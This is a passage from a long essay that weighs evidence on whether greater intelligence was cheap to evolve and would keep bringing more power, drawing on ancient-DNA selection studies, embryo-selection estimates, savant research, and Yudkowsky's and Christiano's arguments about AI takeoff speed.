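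In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks sees Akbari and colleagues' results as confirming his view, nearly twenty years old, that human evolution has recently accelerated. Akbari and colleagues consider that possible, but they think the simplest reading of their results is that the strength of selection on a variant changed over time. For a few variants, selection reversed direction. One that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9 per cent by 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 per cent. If selection on intelligence also reversed from time to time, average intelligence could have changed little over thousands of generations.

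### The last hundred years

Selection on genetic variants linked to schooling has recently reversed in at least one country. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), Augustine Kong and colleagues studied 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with higher polygenic scores for education, especially women, had fewer children and had them later. The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, it would take little more than 600 years to undo an increase like the one Akbari and colleagues found over 10,000 years, though the two studies used different scores.

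Longer schooling does not fully explain why people with higher scores had fewer children, because they still had fewer when Kong and colleagues compared people with the same amount of education. One possible explanation, from Friedman, is that people evolved to find sex and caring for children rewarding, but can get similar rewards without having children, by using contraception or looking after a cat. He expects cleverer people to be better at noticing and exploiting this. The Icelandic study did not test his explanation, and people with higher scores may simply have wanted to do other things in their twenties.

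Research elsewhere gives mixed results. Jonathan Beauchamp reported in 2016 that Americans born between 1931 and 1953 also had fewer children if their genetic scores for education were high. But in 2019 Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay found that Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967 had more children if they scored higher on intelligence tests, and those with the lowest scores had the fewest. The relationship was even stronger between brothers, so differences in family background did not cause it. The Swedish study is more relevant here because it measured intelligence itself rather than genetic scores for education, but it covered only men.

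These trends have had little visible effect on schooling or IQ scores. Icelanders spent far more years in school at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning, even though their average genetic score for schooling fell. In many countries, IQ scores rose by about three points per decade for much of the century, too fast for genetic change to be the cause.

### What polygenic scores cannot show

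A genetic score for education measures more than the effect of a child's own genes. In 2018 Kong and colleagues studied variants that parents carried but did not pass on. These variants still predicted how long the children stayed in school, with about 30 per cent of the effect of the variants the children inherited. The variants that were not passed on could not have affected the children directly, but they may have influenced how the parents raised them, or reflected differences in ancestry or social class. Comparing siblings removes most of this problem, so Akbari and colleagues repeated their analysis with weights estimated within families.

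The same variants can also matter more in one society than another. A 2018 study in Estonia found that genetic scores explained about twice as much of the variation in education and occupational status among people who grew up after Soviet rule ended as among those who grew up under it. If the scores' predictive power can change that much within one country in a generation, they are a very uncertain guide to how the same variants affected Bronze Age herders.

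Polygenic scores are less accurate in populations unlike the one they were developed in. A variant in a score is often a marker for a nearby variant that has the effect, and a marker that predicts the nearby variant in one population may not predict it in another. Differences in average scores between populations can therefore come from the method alone, so they are not reliable evidence of differences in ability.

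### How much variation selection has left unused

Evolution might also have failed to make people smarter because they lacked the necessary genetic variation. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) gives reasons to doubt this. It estimates how much parents could raise a child's IQ by choosing among embryos created by in vitro fertilisation.

About half of the heritable variation lies between children of the same parents. If h² is 0.5, full siblings therefore differ genetically with a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.5/2) = 7.5 IQ points. The expected gain from choosing the best of n embryos is 7.5 points times the number of standard deviations by which the best exceeds the average, which is 0.56 for two embryos and 1.54 for ten. Shulman and Bostrom's figures assume that doctors can measure all of this variation. The last column repeats the calculation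 for a score that explains 5.2 per cent of the variation in intelligence.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain with a perfect score (IQ points) | Gain with a 5.2% score (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 7.8 |

Even the figures in the last column are somewhat high for a real clinic. Part of a score's apparent accuracy comes from family background, which embryos of the same parents share. Many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos, and some embryos never lead to a birth. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing an embryo with the scores then available would raise the child's IQ by about 2.5 points. They also found that in large families the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest. The *Guardian* reported in 2024 that Heliospect Genomics was promising clients a gain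 of more than six points from ten embryos, but that was a marketing claim.

These corrections concern how well people can measure the variation, which exists regardless. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that selecting one embryo in ten for five generations could raise IQ by up to 65 points, if scientists could grow eggs and sperm from embryonic cells. They estimated that combining all the favourable variants would add more than 100 points. Nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up that far beyond the intelligence of anyone who has ever lived, or what else the variants would do.

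Chickens show how much unused variation a species can have and what may go wrong when breeders use it. In a study published in 2014, researchers raised a 1957 strain of meat chicken and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older strain weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. Breeders achieved this in less than fifty years, mostly by using existing variation, but fast-growing chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure and would do badly in the wild. Wild jungle fowl, the ancestors of chickens, also had plenty of variation and had far more time. They stayed small because larger birds did not leave more descendants in the forest, although size later proved extremely useful to farmers.

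## Savants as evidence that cognitive gains were cheap

Breeders needed small changes in a great many genes to turn jungle fowl into modern meat chickens. Savants seem to show that a mind can improve much more abruptly, since a few of them have skills that almost nobody else has, despite inheriting their genes from ordinary parents. In the argument from savants, this is a sign that such skills were easy to evolve.

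### What savants can do

Darold Treffert, a psychiatrist who studied savants for decades, writes in *Savant Syndrome* (2013) that most savant skills fall into five areas: music, art, calendar calculation, mathematics, and mechanical or spatial ability. They always come with an exceptional memory for the subject. Most savants, he says, have only "splinter skills", such as knowing bus timetables or sports trivia by heart. Others have a talent that stands out even among people without disabilities, and a very few have a skill that would make anyone a prodigy. Fewer than a hundred of these prodigious savants are on record, according to the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman in Scientific American's *Where do Savant Skills Come From?*

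Calendar calculation is the easiest skill to verify, because anyone with a table of dates can check the answers. Given a date such as 31 July 1914, the savant says within seconds that it was a Friday. A year can begin on any of seven days and may or may not be a leap year, so there are only 14 possible calendars. Between 1901 and 2099 the pattern repeats every 28 years, so 4 July fell on a Saturday in both 1998 and 2026. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* reports that savants pick up these rules from seeing only a few calendars. They can also use the rules in reverse, for instance to list the years in which March begins on a Friday.

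For music, the best evidence Kaufman describes is an experiment by John Sloboda and colleagues with an autistic man called NP, whose IQ was about 60. They played him an unfamiliar piano piece in an ordinary key. After about 12 minutes and no more than four hearings, he played it back almost perfectly, and he could still do so the next day. A professional pianist managed only the first eight bars well, and no other professional they tested did even half as well as NP. The first pianist did better than NP on an atonal piece, which has no key. By the third attempt she could play the first 12 bars, but NP was still making mistakes, and he then refused to go on. He could remember only five digits in a row. NP apparently had an exceptional grasp of how ordinary music works, rather than an exact memory of the sounds.

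The most famous report of savant arithmetic is much less reliable. The neurologist Oliver Sacks wrote in 1985 about autistic twins who amused themselves by exchanging very large prime numbers. He said he joined in using a book that listed primes of up to ten digits. Makoto Yamaguchi later questioned whether such a book could exist. There are about 455 million primes of up to ten digits, so listing them all at a thousand to a page would take about 455,000 pages.

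Savants' drawings are direct evidence of their abilities. Nadia, an autistic girl in England, drew lively horses in perspective at three and a half, when she had almost no language. Stephen Wiltshire draws panoramas of whole cities after a short helicopter flight. Only a building-by-building comparison with photographs could establish whether he gets every floor and window right, as admirers sometimes say.

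### How common the skills are

The familiar figure that one autistic person in ten is a savant comes from a 1978 postal survey by the psychologist Bernard Rimland, in which parents reported special abilities in 531 of 5,400 autistic children (Treffert 2009, *The savant syndrome*). Later studies found higher rates, including those by Sven Bölte and Fritz Poustka (2004), Howlin, Goode and colleagues (2009, *Savant skills in autism*), and Emily Bennett and Pamela Heaton (2012). Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014, *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*) found the highest rate and explained how the definitions differed.

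| Study | Autistic people | What counted | Share with a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimland | 5,400 | any special ability that parents reported | 9.8% |
| Bölte and Poustka | 254 | a current skill above the person's own general level and above others of that age | 13% |
| Howlin and colleagues | 137 | an outstanding skill that parents reported, or a high score on part of an IQ test | 28.5% |
| Bennett and Heaton | 125 | a skill that parents found outstanding given the child's general level | 42% |
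| Meilleur and colleagues | 254 | as for Bölte and Poustka, but at any time in the person's life | 62.6% |

The higher figures mostly describe fairly modest abilities. Howlin and colleagues' study counted a score as high if it was one standard deviation above the general population's average and well above the person's own average. About one person in six scores that high on any single test. Parents also cannot judge exactly how their child's memory compares with other children's. Laurent Mottron, one of Meilleur's co-authors, said in The Transmitter's *Extraordinary minds* that savant ability forms a bell curve, like intelligence, and that only a few autistic people at its high end surpass most people without autism.

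About half of all savants are not autistic. Treffert estimates that roughly one in 1,400 people with an intellectual disability or brain disorder other than autism has savant skills. Even allowing for looser definitions in the autism studies, the rate among autistic people is so much higher that autism probably makes these skills more likely.

### Kim Peek, Shereshevskii and the evidence for perfect memory

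Kim Peek, who died in 2009, was the main inspiration for the film *Rain Man*. Brain scans showed that he had no corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that normally joins the two halves of the brain, and that his cerebellum was abnormal. In 1988 his overall IQ score was 87, an average of some very high and some very low results. Kaufman reports that Peek's reasoning was like a five-year-old's and that he needed help to dress.

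He became famous for claims that he knew about 12,000 books by heart and could read two pages at once, one with each eye. These claims come from people who knew him and from public appearances where he answered audience questions. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of either claim. The appearances leave little doubt that he knew an astonishing amount, but answering questions about a book is much easier than reciting it. A good test would have been to give him an unfamiliar book and later ask him to continue from randomly chosen lines.

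Shereshevskii's memory is better documented, because Luria tested it repeatedly for decades. Shereshevskii could study a table of numbers for a few minutes and then recite it in any direction, and he could still recall some tables many years later. But he also used a technique that performers had used since ancient times, and he became a professional performer himself. He imagined walking along a Moscow street and leaving each item somewhere on the way. He once left out an egg because he had pictured it against a white wall and walked past without seeing it.

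### Skills that appear after brain damage

Treffert describes several people who acquired savant skills. A nine-year-old boy became unusually good with machines after a bullet wound to the left side of his brain made him mute, deaf and partly paralysed. An eight-year-old began to calculate dates after surgeons removed the left half of his brain. The neurologist Bruce Miller reported on 12 people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys the front and sides of the brain, who developed artistic or musical skills as their dementia got worse.

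If damage alone can bring out a skill, the brain must already have contained most of what the skill requires. These cases are therefore good evidence that savants differ from other people in only a small way. But tens of millions of people injure their brains every year, so a few would take up painting or the piano by chance. Kaufman also notes that Miller's patients painted compulsively and repeated the same designs many times. Some of their skill may have come from practice they would not have done before they fell ill.

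### How they do it

Treffert thinks that savants draw on "genetic memory", detailed knowledge that people inherit but normally cannot reach, because he sees no other way for them to know things they never learned. Kaufman replies that genes contain instructions for making proteins, which are very different from knowledge of music or dates. Calendar calculation is an especially bad example for Treffert, because the Gregorian calendar dates from 1582, and about sixteen generations is far too short a time for human genes to have acquired its rules.

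In *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, the neuroscientist Allan Snyder proposes a different kind of hidden ability. He argues that everyone's brain registers raw detail but normally keeps it out of awareness, so we are aware only of the finished interpretation, such as "a horse". He thinks savants can access the detail because the part of the brain that suppresses it is not working properly.

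Snyder tested this by using magnetic pulses to disrupt the left anterior temporal lobe in healthy volunteers. In a 2006 experiment, 12 people guessed how many dots had flashed on a screen. Ten guessed more accurately right after the pulses, and eight of those got worse again as the effect wore off. In an earlier experiment, only a minority of volunteers drew differently, and their drawings changed more in style than in quality. The samples were tiny, most of the positive results come from Snyder's own group, and large independent replications seem to be lacking. He also reported that a weak electric current helped people solve puzzles, but a 2015 meta-analysis found no reliable effect on healthy adults' thinking from a single session of such stimulation. His theory could still be right, but the experiments are not strong evidence for it.

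Other accounts emphasise attention and motivation. They propose that autistic people notice parts before wholes, and that some become absorbed in a subject full of regular patterns. Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, compared autistic savants with other autistic people and with people who were neither autistic nor savants. The savants reported more sensitivity to sights and sounds, more obsessional behaviour and a stronger interest in systems. *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants* (2017) reports that child savants had much better working memory than other children. Not every savant has this advantage, since NP had a poor memory for digits.

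The effect of practice on an ordinary person is clearer. The psychologist Anders Ericsson and colleagues reported in 1980 on a student, SF, who could at first remember about seven digits in a row. After 230 hours of practice over 20 months, he could remember 79. He was a keen runner and grouped the digits as race times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds for a mile. His memory for letters did not improve, because he could not group them in this way.

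Competitors at memory championships have gone much further and can learn more than 500 digits in five minutes. Most use the same imaginary walk as Shereshevskii. In a 2017 study, Martin Dresler and colleagues taught the method to people with no experience of it. They could recall fewer than 30 of 72 words before training and more than 60 after six weeks. At mental arithmetic contests, the best calendar calculators name the weekday for more than 60 dates in a minute.

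Trained people can therefore match or beat savants at calendar dates and memorising digits. NP's playing is harder to explain by practice alone, since the professionals had practised for years too. His brain may have learned music unusually quickly, and he had listened to it obsessively since early childhood.

### The argument and its two conclusions

The argument from savants has four steps.

1. Savants far exceed the norm in a mental skill.
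2. The biological difference between a savant and other people is small.
3. Evolution could therefore have spread the skill cheaply.
4. It did not.

The second step rests on how complex organs evolve. Suppose some new brain machinery needed ten gene variants, and one person in ten carried each of them. Only one person in ten billion would carry all ten, and her children would probably inherit only some of them. Selection therefore builds complex machinery piece by piece, and each piece becomes common before the next one that depends on it. Nobody is born with complex new brain machinery that the rest of the species lacks, so a savant must have a fairly small change in machinery that everyone has, which may include damage to it.

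People can draw opposite conclusions from the four steps. One is that such abilities were of little use, which supports the argument from missing selection. The other is that evolution did not select for them, so large gains in ability may still be easy to achieve for anyone who wants them for other reasons, just as large chickens were easy to breed. Both conclusions require that the abilities brought few extra descendants. They differ on whether the abilities could bring power, and the four steps provide no evidence on that question.

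Most savant skills would have been useless in the Stone Age, so selection did not favor them. Nobody needed to know the weekday of a distant date, and nobody had a piano on which to play back a sonata. Memory is the main exception, because a forager could use a detailed memory of where food and water were. Selection can produce such a memory in other animals. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of seeds in thousands of places each autumn and finds enough of them to live through the winter. If our ancestors had depended on that kind of memory as much, humans might well have it too.

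The third step also leaves out the time it takes to practise a skill. If savants are people who cannot stop practising, the biological change behind their skill may be small, but three hours of practice a day takes up nearly a fifth of waking life. A forager who spent that time on number patterns would have had less time to find food.

### From one skill to intelligence

A savant's memory might not have made people more intelligent in the broad sense, even if evolution could have given it to everyone. Luria asked Shereshevskii to memorise a table whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6. Shereshevskii recalled it without noticing the pattern. NP and Peek could not look after themselves, and SF's training in memorising digits did not help him memorise letters.

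John Tooby, who helped to propose the cognitive niche, believed that all intelligence is like this. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) states the law as "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others." He thought that evolution had built the human mind by joining many specialised programs, each a kind of savant, and that engineers would have to build artificial intelligence the same way because there was no master algorithm to discover.

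If Tooby was right, intelligence would consist of skills like those of savants, so savants would be good evidence about it. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which conflicts with the law, so it fits Shereshevskii better than it fits most clever people. The law also conflicts with later progress in AI, where developers have used one general training method to produce models that can write programs, translate and solve hard mathematical problems.

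### Humphrey's lost memory

Humphrey (2002), in *The Deformed Transformed*, cites savants as evidence against the idea that human ability has reached a ceiling. Some biologists argue that selection has already improved the brain as far as it can, and that harmful mutations keep most people below the maximum. Humphrey partly agrees, but argues that savants must cope with mutations like everyone else, and some still reach levels far above the norm. He also points to simple treatments that seem to raise ability. In one report, newborns given extra oxygen had unusually high IQs at age eight.

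Neither example is strong evidence against the ceiling. The proposed limit is on general intelligence, and NP did not exceed it by playing the piano with an IQ of 60. The babies in the oxygen report had failing lungs, and doctors had passed their blood through a machine that added oxygen. A later Dutch study of children treated this way found an average IQ of about 100.

Humphrey's own explanation comes from the botanist Nehemiah Grew, who wrote in 1701 that if people had been giants, they would have relied on strength instead of inventing "innumerable Engines." Humphrey suggests that losing an ability can leave a species better off if its members have to invent a replacement. He thinks that early humans had something like photographic memory and lost it through a mutation. Without it, they had to look for general rules instead of remembering every case, which led to abstract thought and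 prepared the way for language. Savants with extraordinary memories would be throwbacks, like a whale caught off Vancouver in 1919 that had hind legs.

Humphrey's evidence that the ancestors had such memories comes from an experiment by Donald Farrer in the 1960s. Three chimpanzees saw a picture above a row of other pictures and had to touch the one that matched. Each of the 24 rows always had the same correct answer. Once the chimpanzees were right 90 per cent of the time, Farrer hid the top picture. They still chose correctly in at least 90 per cent of trials, so they had memorised each row's answer and had not needed to match the pictures. Humphrey believes that people would find this nearly impossible. But Farrer did not test people, and anyone who learns to read Chinese memorises a few thousand characters.

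Another problem with the theory is how the loss would have spread. Humphrey argues that a replacement at least as good as the lost ability will usually be better. This is true for people who find such a replacement, but whether the loss spreads also depends on how the others fare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forgetful people have a fitness of 1.10 if they find a better method and 0.70 if they fail, while everyone else has 1.00. Forgetfulness then spreads only if more than three-quarters of forgetful people succeed. And once one of them has found the method, people with good memories can copy it and have both advantages.

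Humphrey proposes that people intelligent enough to solve problems effortlessly miss out on the help and friendship of others. He cites a man whom the police in New London, Connecticut, rejected because his IQ was 125. But the police said they feared that a clever recruit would get bored and leave soon after expensive training.

### Ayumu's numbers

Five years after Humphrey's essay, experiments with a young chimpanzee called Ayumu seemed to confirm the essay's view of chimpanzee memory. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, at Kyoto University, had taught Ayumu to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the crucial test, five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them, and he had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. He succeeded in about 80 per cent of trials, compared with about 40 per cent for university students.

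Ayumu had practised far more than the students had. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns let two people practise the task, and both became as accurate as he was. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported a similar result the following year. No other chimpanzee did as well as Ayumu, including the older ones in the original study. His speed is still impressive, but these results don't show that humans lost a memory ability that chimpanzees kept.

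### Whether disability is the price

Hills and Hertwig regard savants as natural evidence of a trade-off between abilities, and Algernon's law implies that such a dramatic gain should have a serious drawback. Ploeger, van der Maas and colleagues (2009) suggest in *Why did the savant syndrome not spread in the population?* that the drawback might be unavoidable because the mutations responsible act very early in the embryo, when its developing parts strongly affect one another. A mutation that acted at that stage and improved memory would almost always disturb something else. As evidence, they cite the autism and minor physical abnormalities that many savants have.

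If they are right, the third step of the argument fails, because even a small mutation is a large disadvantage if it also causes a severe disability. In a 2013 Swedish study, autistic men had about a quarter as many children as other men, and autistic women about half as many as other women. At those rates, selection would quickly remove a mutation that caused both autism and a brilliant memory, however useful the memory was.

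But savants are a poor group in which to look for a link between talent and disability, because the usual definition of a savant requires both. If an astonishing memory were equally common in people with and without disabilities, doctors would still find that every savant had a disability, because they would not call the others savants. Bennett (2012), in *An Investigation into the Clinical and Cognitive Correlates of Savant Skills*, describes how outstanding talents in autistic people of normal or high intelligence led researchers to reconsider the definition.

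Comparisons among autistic people avoid part of this problem, and they count against the idea that intellectual disability is the trade-off for special skills. Meilleur and colleagues found special skills more often in participants with higher intelligence. A newer study, summarised in Simply Psychology's *Identification Of Exceptional Skills In Autistic Children*, found no significant relationship between exceptional skills and either intellectual disability or the severity of autism. According to *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*, autistic people with special abilities tend to have fewer autistic traits or better social skills than other autistic people.

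Individual savants also seldom lose their skill as they learn other things. In Treffert's experience, training the talent usually improves a savant's language and daily living skills too. People who believe in a trade-off often cite Nadia, who stopped drawing realistically after intensive help with language, but Treffert calls her an exception. However, practice is different from brain development, so a person could gain language without losing music even if the original mutation had harmed language and helped music.

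Autism itself could still be one of the drawbacks that come with savant skills. In the general population, children with special abilities have more autistic traits than other children, and an intense interest in patterns might produce both the skill and some of the social difficulty. The intellectual disability that often accompanies savant skills looks more like a separate effect or a separate condition.

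### A fast-changing neuron

Genetic research offers some evidence that selection on the human brain as a whole made autism more likely. Starr and Fraser (2025), in *A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type*, used data on more than a million neurons from six species to measure how active each gene is in different types of neuron. Common types generally changed less during evolution than rare ones, presumably because a harmful change in a common type does more damage. But in the human line, the most common type in the cortex, which carries signals between its regions, changed much faster than expected.

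Many genes linked to autism had become less active in these neurons in humans than in chimpanzees. Differences in diet or age could have caused this, so Starr and Fraser studied clusters of brain tissue grown from cells that contained both a human and a chimpanzee genome. Because both genomes were in the same cells, any difference in their activity had to be genetic. If selection had played no part, the human copy should have been the less active one in about half of the genes that differed. Instead, it was less active about twice as often as the chimpanzee copy. Chance would produce an imbalance this large about three times in a thousand.

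They suggest that this moved all humans closer to a threshold. One of the genes, *DLG4*, is 2.5 times less active in humans than in chimpanzees, and losing one of its two copies causes autism in people. If a chimpanzee's level is 100 and a human's is 40, losing a copy would leave the chimpanzee with 50 and the human with 20. If the threshold were at 30, only the human would fall below it.

The finding supports the idea that natural selection in humans favored changes that raised the risk of autism because they also brought a benefit, but nobody knows what the benefit was. Starr and Fraser mention slower brain development and language as possibilities. The change might also have made up for a problem that larger brains had created. The ape samples came from only a few animals, and the study did not look at savants or intelligence. The result could be read as a hint that further changes in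 the same direction would be dangerous, but it doesn't show that a savant's skill comes from those genes.

### Very able people without a disability

People who are exceptionally able and otherwise healthy are better evidence than savants that gains in intelligence can come with few drawbacks. Some people even have exceptional memories with no obvious drawback. Since 2006, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, have found dozens of people who can say what they did on almost any day of their adult lives. Most live ordinary lives, although many have obsessive habits. But their ability is as narrow as a savant's. They are not much better than other people at most laboratory memory tests, and they form false memories just as easily.

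People with very high general ability also avoid that problem. One American study followed 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13. By 38, about 44 per cent had a doctorate or an equivalent degree in law or medicine, compared with a few per cent of Americans. Such ability is clearly useful in a modern society, and most of these people had no disability that offset it.

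Very able people differ from savants in how they came to be exceptional. A 2015 study of Swedish conscripts and their brothers found that high intelligence has the same sorts of genetic and environmental influences as differences in intelligence among everyone else. Very able people seem to have an unusually lucky combination of many common variants, each with a tiny effect, rather than one mutation with a large effect. Their children inherit only part of the combination, so it could never have spread as a unit, but selection could still have spread the separate variants gradually.

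The argument is therefore stronger when it starts from a gifted mathematician instead of a calendar calculator, though it no longer shows that evolution was one small step away from making everyone brilliant. It shows that a healthy person can have general ability far above average, and that the genetic variants behind that ability were available to selection. Since such talent doesn't always come with a disability, something else must explain why those variants spread slowly.

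## Whether still more intelligence would bring still more power

The argument from human dominance works only if greater intelligence keeps bringing greater power above the human level. The fossil record ends at that level, so anyone who uses it as evidence has to extrapolate a curve beyond its last point. The reliability of that extrapolation depends on the shape of the curve and on what it measures.

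### The shape of the human record

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks what would happen if an intelligent machine kept using its intelligence to improve its own design. He compares this to the chain reaction that Enrico Fermi's team started in a pile of uranium in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of k new ones. With k at 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes, but with k below 1 it would have died out. Suppose each gain in a machine's intelligence likewise leads to a further gain k times as large. If k is 0.5, a first gain of 1 unit leads to a total gain of no more than 2 units. If k is 1.5, the tenth further gain alone is about 58 units.

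Yudkowsky expects explosive growth, partly because of how human brains evolved. A body can use energy for its brain or for something else, such as its immune system, and selection should shift energy between them until a little extra does about as much for fitness in either place. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would add little to fitness, the saved energy should go elsewhere and the brain should shrink. But the brains of human ancestors grew. Yudkowsky concludes that better-organised brains made extra brain tissue more valuable, so the returns to thinking cannot have been falling steeply.

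Brains could also have grown because hunting or cooking made energy easier to get. A larger brain could then have become worth the energy it used, even if each addition was less useful than the last. Yudkowsky himself accepts that the returns may have levelled off recently, which would fit the evidence that brains have shrunk since the ice age.

He also argues from the pace of evolution. If each step up had been ten times as hard as the one before, *Homo erectus* would have taken far longer to become *Homo sapiens* than *Australopithecus* took to become *Homo erectus*, but it did not. Tattersall's averages for brain volume support this argument. They rise by about 200 millilitres per million years between *Australopithecus afarensis* and *Homo ergaster*, and by more than 400 between *Homo ergaster* and early *Homo sapiens*.

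Faster growth doesn't prove that improvements were becoming easier to find, because selection for intelligence may have become stronger. Yudkowsky accepts this, since a contest between two people is more likely to depend on brains than a contest between two scorpions. But he argues that the evolution of better brains would almost have stopped if they had come to add very little to fitness. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes around 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and needs 875 generations. One with an advantage a hundred times smaller has a 0.06 per cent chance and needs 87,500 generations, or about two and a half million years.

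This reasoning gives a minimum for how much each improvement in intelligence increased fitness, but not for how much it increased power. A man slightly cleverer than his rivals may attract far more mates without being able to do much more than they can. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this kind of selection would make the returns on intelligence look larger than they were.

His remaining evidence is that only one species is so far ahead in intelligence. If gains had kept getting harder, the leader should have slowed down and others started to catch up, perhaps with chimpanzees developing a simple language. By contrast, millions of species are poisonous, and none has poisons so good that it has driven out the rest. But human ancestors did have close competitors, including the Neanderthals, who died out after *Homo sapiens* reached their territory. A species with only a small lead can end up alone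 if it displaces its closest competitors.

The strongest part of the case is the more modest claim that each step up in intelligence does not require exponentially more computing power, as some people think it does. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and John von Neumann's was less than twice the size of an average person's, so large gains in ability have come without enormous gains in brain size. Yudkowsky knows of no reason why further gains should suddenly become much harder just above the human level. He also thinks people are obviously badly designed for some kinds of thinking, as most of them cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

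### What evolution was selecting for

In a few million years, apes that used sticks evolved into humans who have been to the moon, so many people expect a similarly abrupt rise in AI's abilities. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) disputes the comparison. He argues that chimpanzees were hardly selected for designing technology or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could have gone unused for millions of years. Once these abilities became an advantage, evolution quickly made the easy improvements. AI developers want useful machines from the start and should make the easy improvements as they go, so Christiano expects AI to become useful much more smoothly.

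The meat chicken shows how this could mislead. A graph of chicken weights over the centuries would bend sharply at the point when breeders started selecting for weight, but we could learn little from the bend about how hard it is to make a heavy bird slightly heavier. Christiano adds that human intelligence benefits groups much more than the individuals on whom selection acts, as in the case of the woman with the net.

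He still expects greater intelligence to bring substantial power. In his "slow" takeoff, the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within a single year, whereas at recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years. If he is right, the leap from apes to humans is poor evidence of how much power a given gain in intelligence brings, whether someone wants to argue that it brings a lot or a little.

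The essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* tests Christiano's explanation by asking why chimpanzees never developed a culture like ours. Perhaps culture is of little use until copying is accurate. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for ten learners on average, and at 95 per cent it lasts for twenty. A small gain in ability could then produce an abrupt gain in power even if evolution had favoured culture all along, and machines might cross a similar threshold. Or perhaps selection missed culture because it requires cooperation. Speech is useless without a listener, and the listener risks being deceived. This would support Christiano, but chimpanzees help one another in other ways, so the obstacle cannot have been absolute. The essay's very rough estimates are 40 per cent for the first explanation, 45 per cent for the second, and 15 per cent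 for the possibility that culture was too complex to evolve in an ape's brain.

The essay also argues that developers may miss some easy gains. Most AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the 1969 book *Perceptrons*, though these networks now underlie nearly all advanced AI. Developers train a system on tasks they can measure and hope the skills carry over to others, rather than building each ability separately, so they could overlook a valuable ability for much the same reason that evolution did.

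Breeding experiments could help decide between Yudkowsky and Christiano. If a few dozen generations of selection for accurate copying produced animals that built up techniques over time, evolution must have left easy gains unused. The flies that became good learners in about two dozen generations slightly favour Christiano. If the animals improved only after thousands of generations, with each change depending on earlier ones, the human leap would look more like a real increase in the returns to better brains.

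The history of AI is more direct evidence, since people were trying to improve the abilities they measured. According to Grace, chess programs took about forty years to go from human amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997, which looks more like Christiano's steady climb than a leap. But chess is a single skill, and Yudkowsky's claim is about minds that can improve at everything, including designing minds. A smooth climb would also show only that power arrives gradually, not where it stops.

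### How far ability takes people

For decades, the Swedish military tested almost every man in the country at 18. The tests covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, and a psychologist interviewed each recruit to judge traits such as persistence and emotional stability. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) matched the results for 1.3 million men with their later careers. About 26,000 of them were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010.

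The typical head of a large company, with assets of at least 1.3 billion dollars, had scored in the top 17 per cent on the cognitive tests, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. The interview score predicted who would become a chief executive better than the tests did, and height also helped predict it. Adams and colleagues combined the three traits and found that the typical large-company head ranked in the top 5 per cent. But for every large-company head, more than a hundred other men in management ranked above that typical head and did not run a large company in those years. The three traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received.

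Men who scored in the top 4 per cent for ability were still about four times as likely as the average man to head a large company, holding some 17 per cent of these posts. According to Science Norway, the researchers suggested that many of the cleverest people may not want such a post because they think the pressure and uncertainty are not worth the money.

Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern among Sweden's local politicians and members of parliament, who scored higher on the same tests, on average, than the people they represented. The difference remained when the researchers took family background into account.

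Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues (2023) found an apparent limit to the link between test scores and pay. Among 59,000 Swedish men, average scores rose with pay up to about 60,000 euros a year. Above that, they levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

High scores could still increase people's pay despite Keuschnigg and colleagues' result, which is better evidence that luck, family and connections matter a great deal at the top. Suppose 1,000 people of ordinary ability earn 30,000 euros each and 100 clever people earn 60,000, and then one person in a hundred in each group gets rich by luck. Everyone still earning 60,000 euros is clever, but only one of the eleven rich people is, even though being clever doubled ordinary earnings and did not reduce anyone's chance of getting rich.

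Researchers disagree about whether very high IQ scores can be a handicap. John Antonakis and colleagues (2017) tested 379 middle managers and found that ratings of their leadership rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The researchers had predicted this from a theory that people find it hard to follow someone much cleverer than themselves. Matt Brown and colleagues (2021) looked for such turning points in four long-term studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. They found that higher ability in youth went with better results in most areas of later life, including education, work and health, and they found no level at which it stopped helping.

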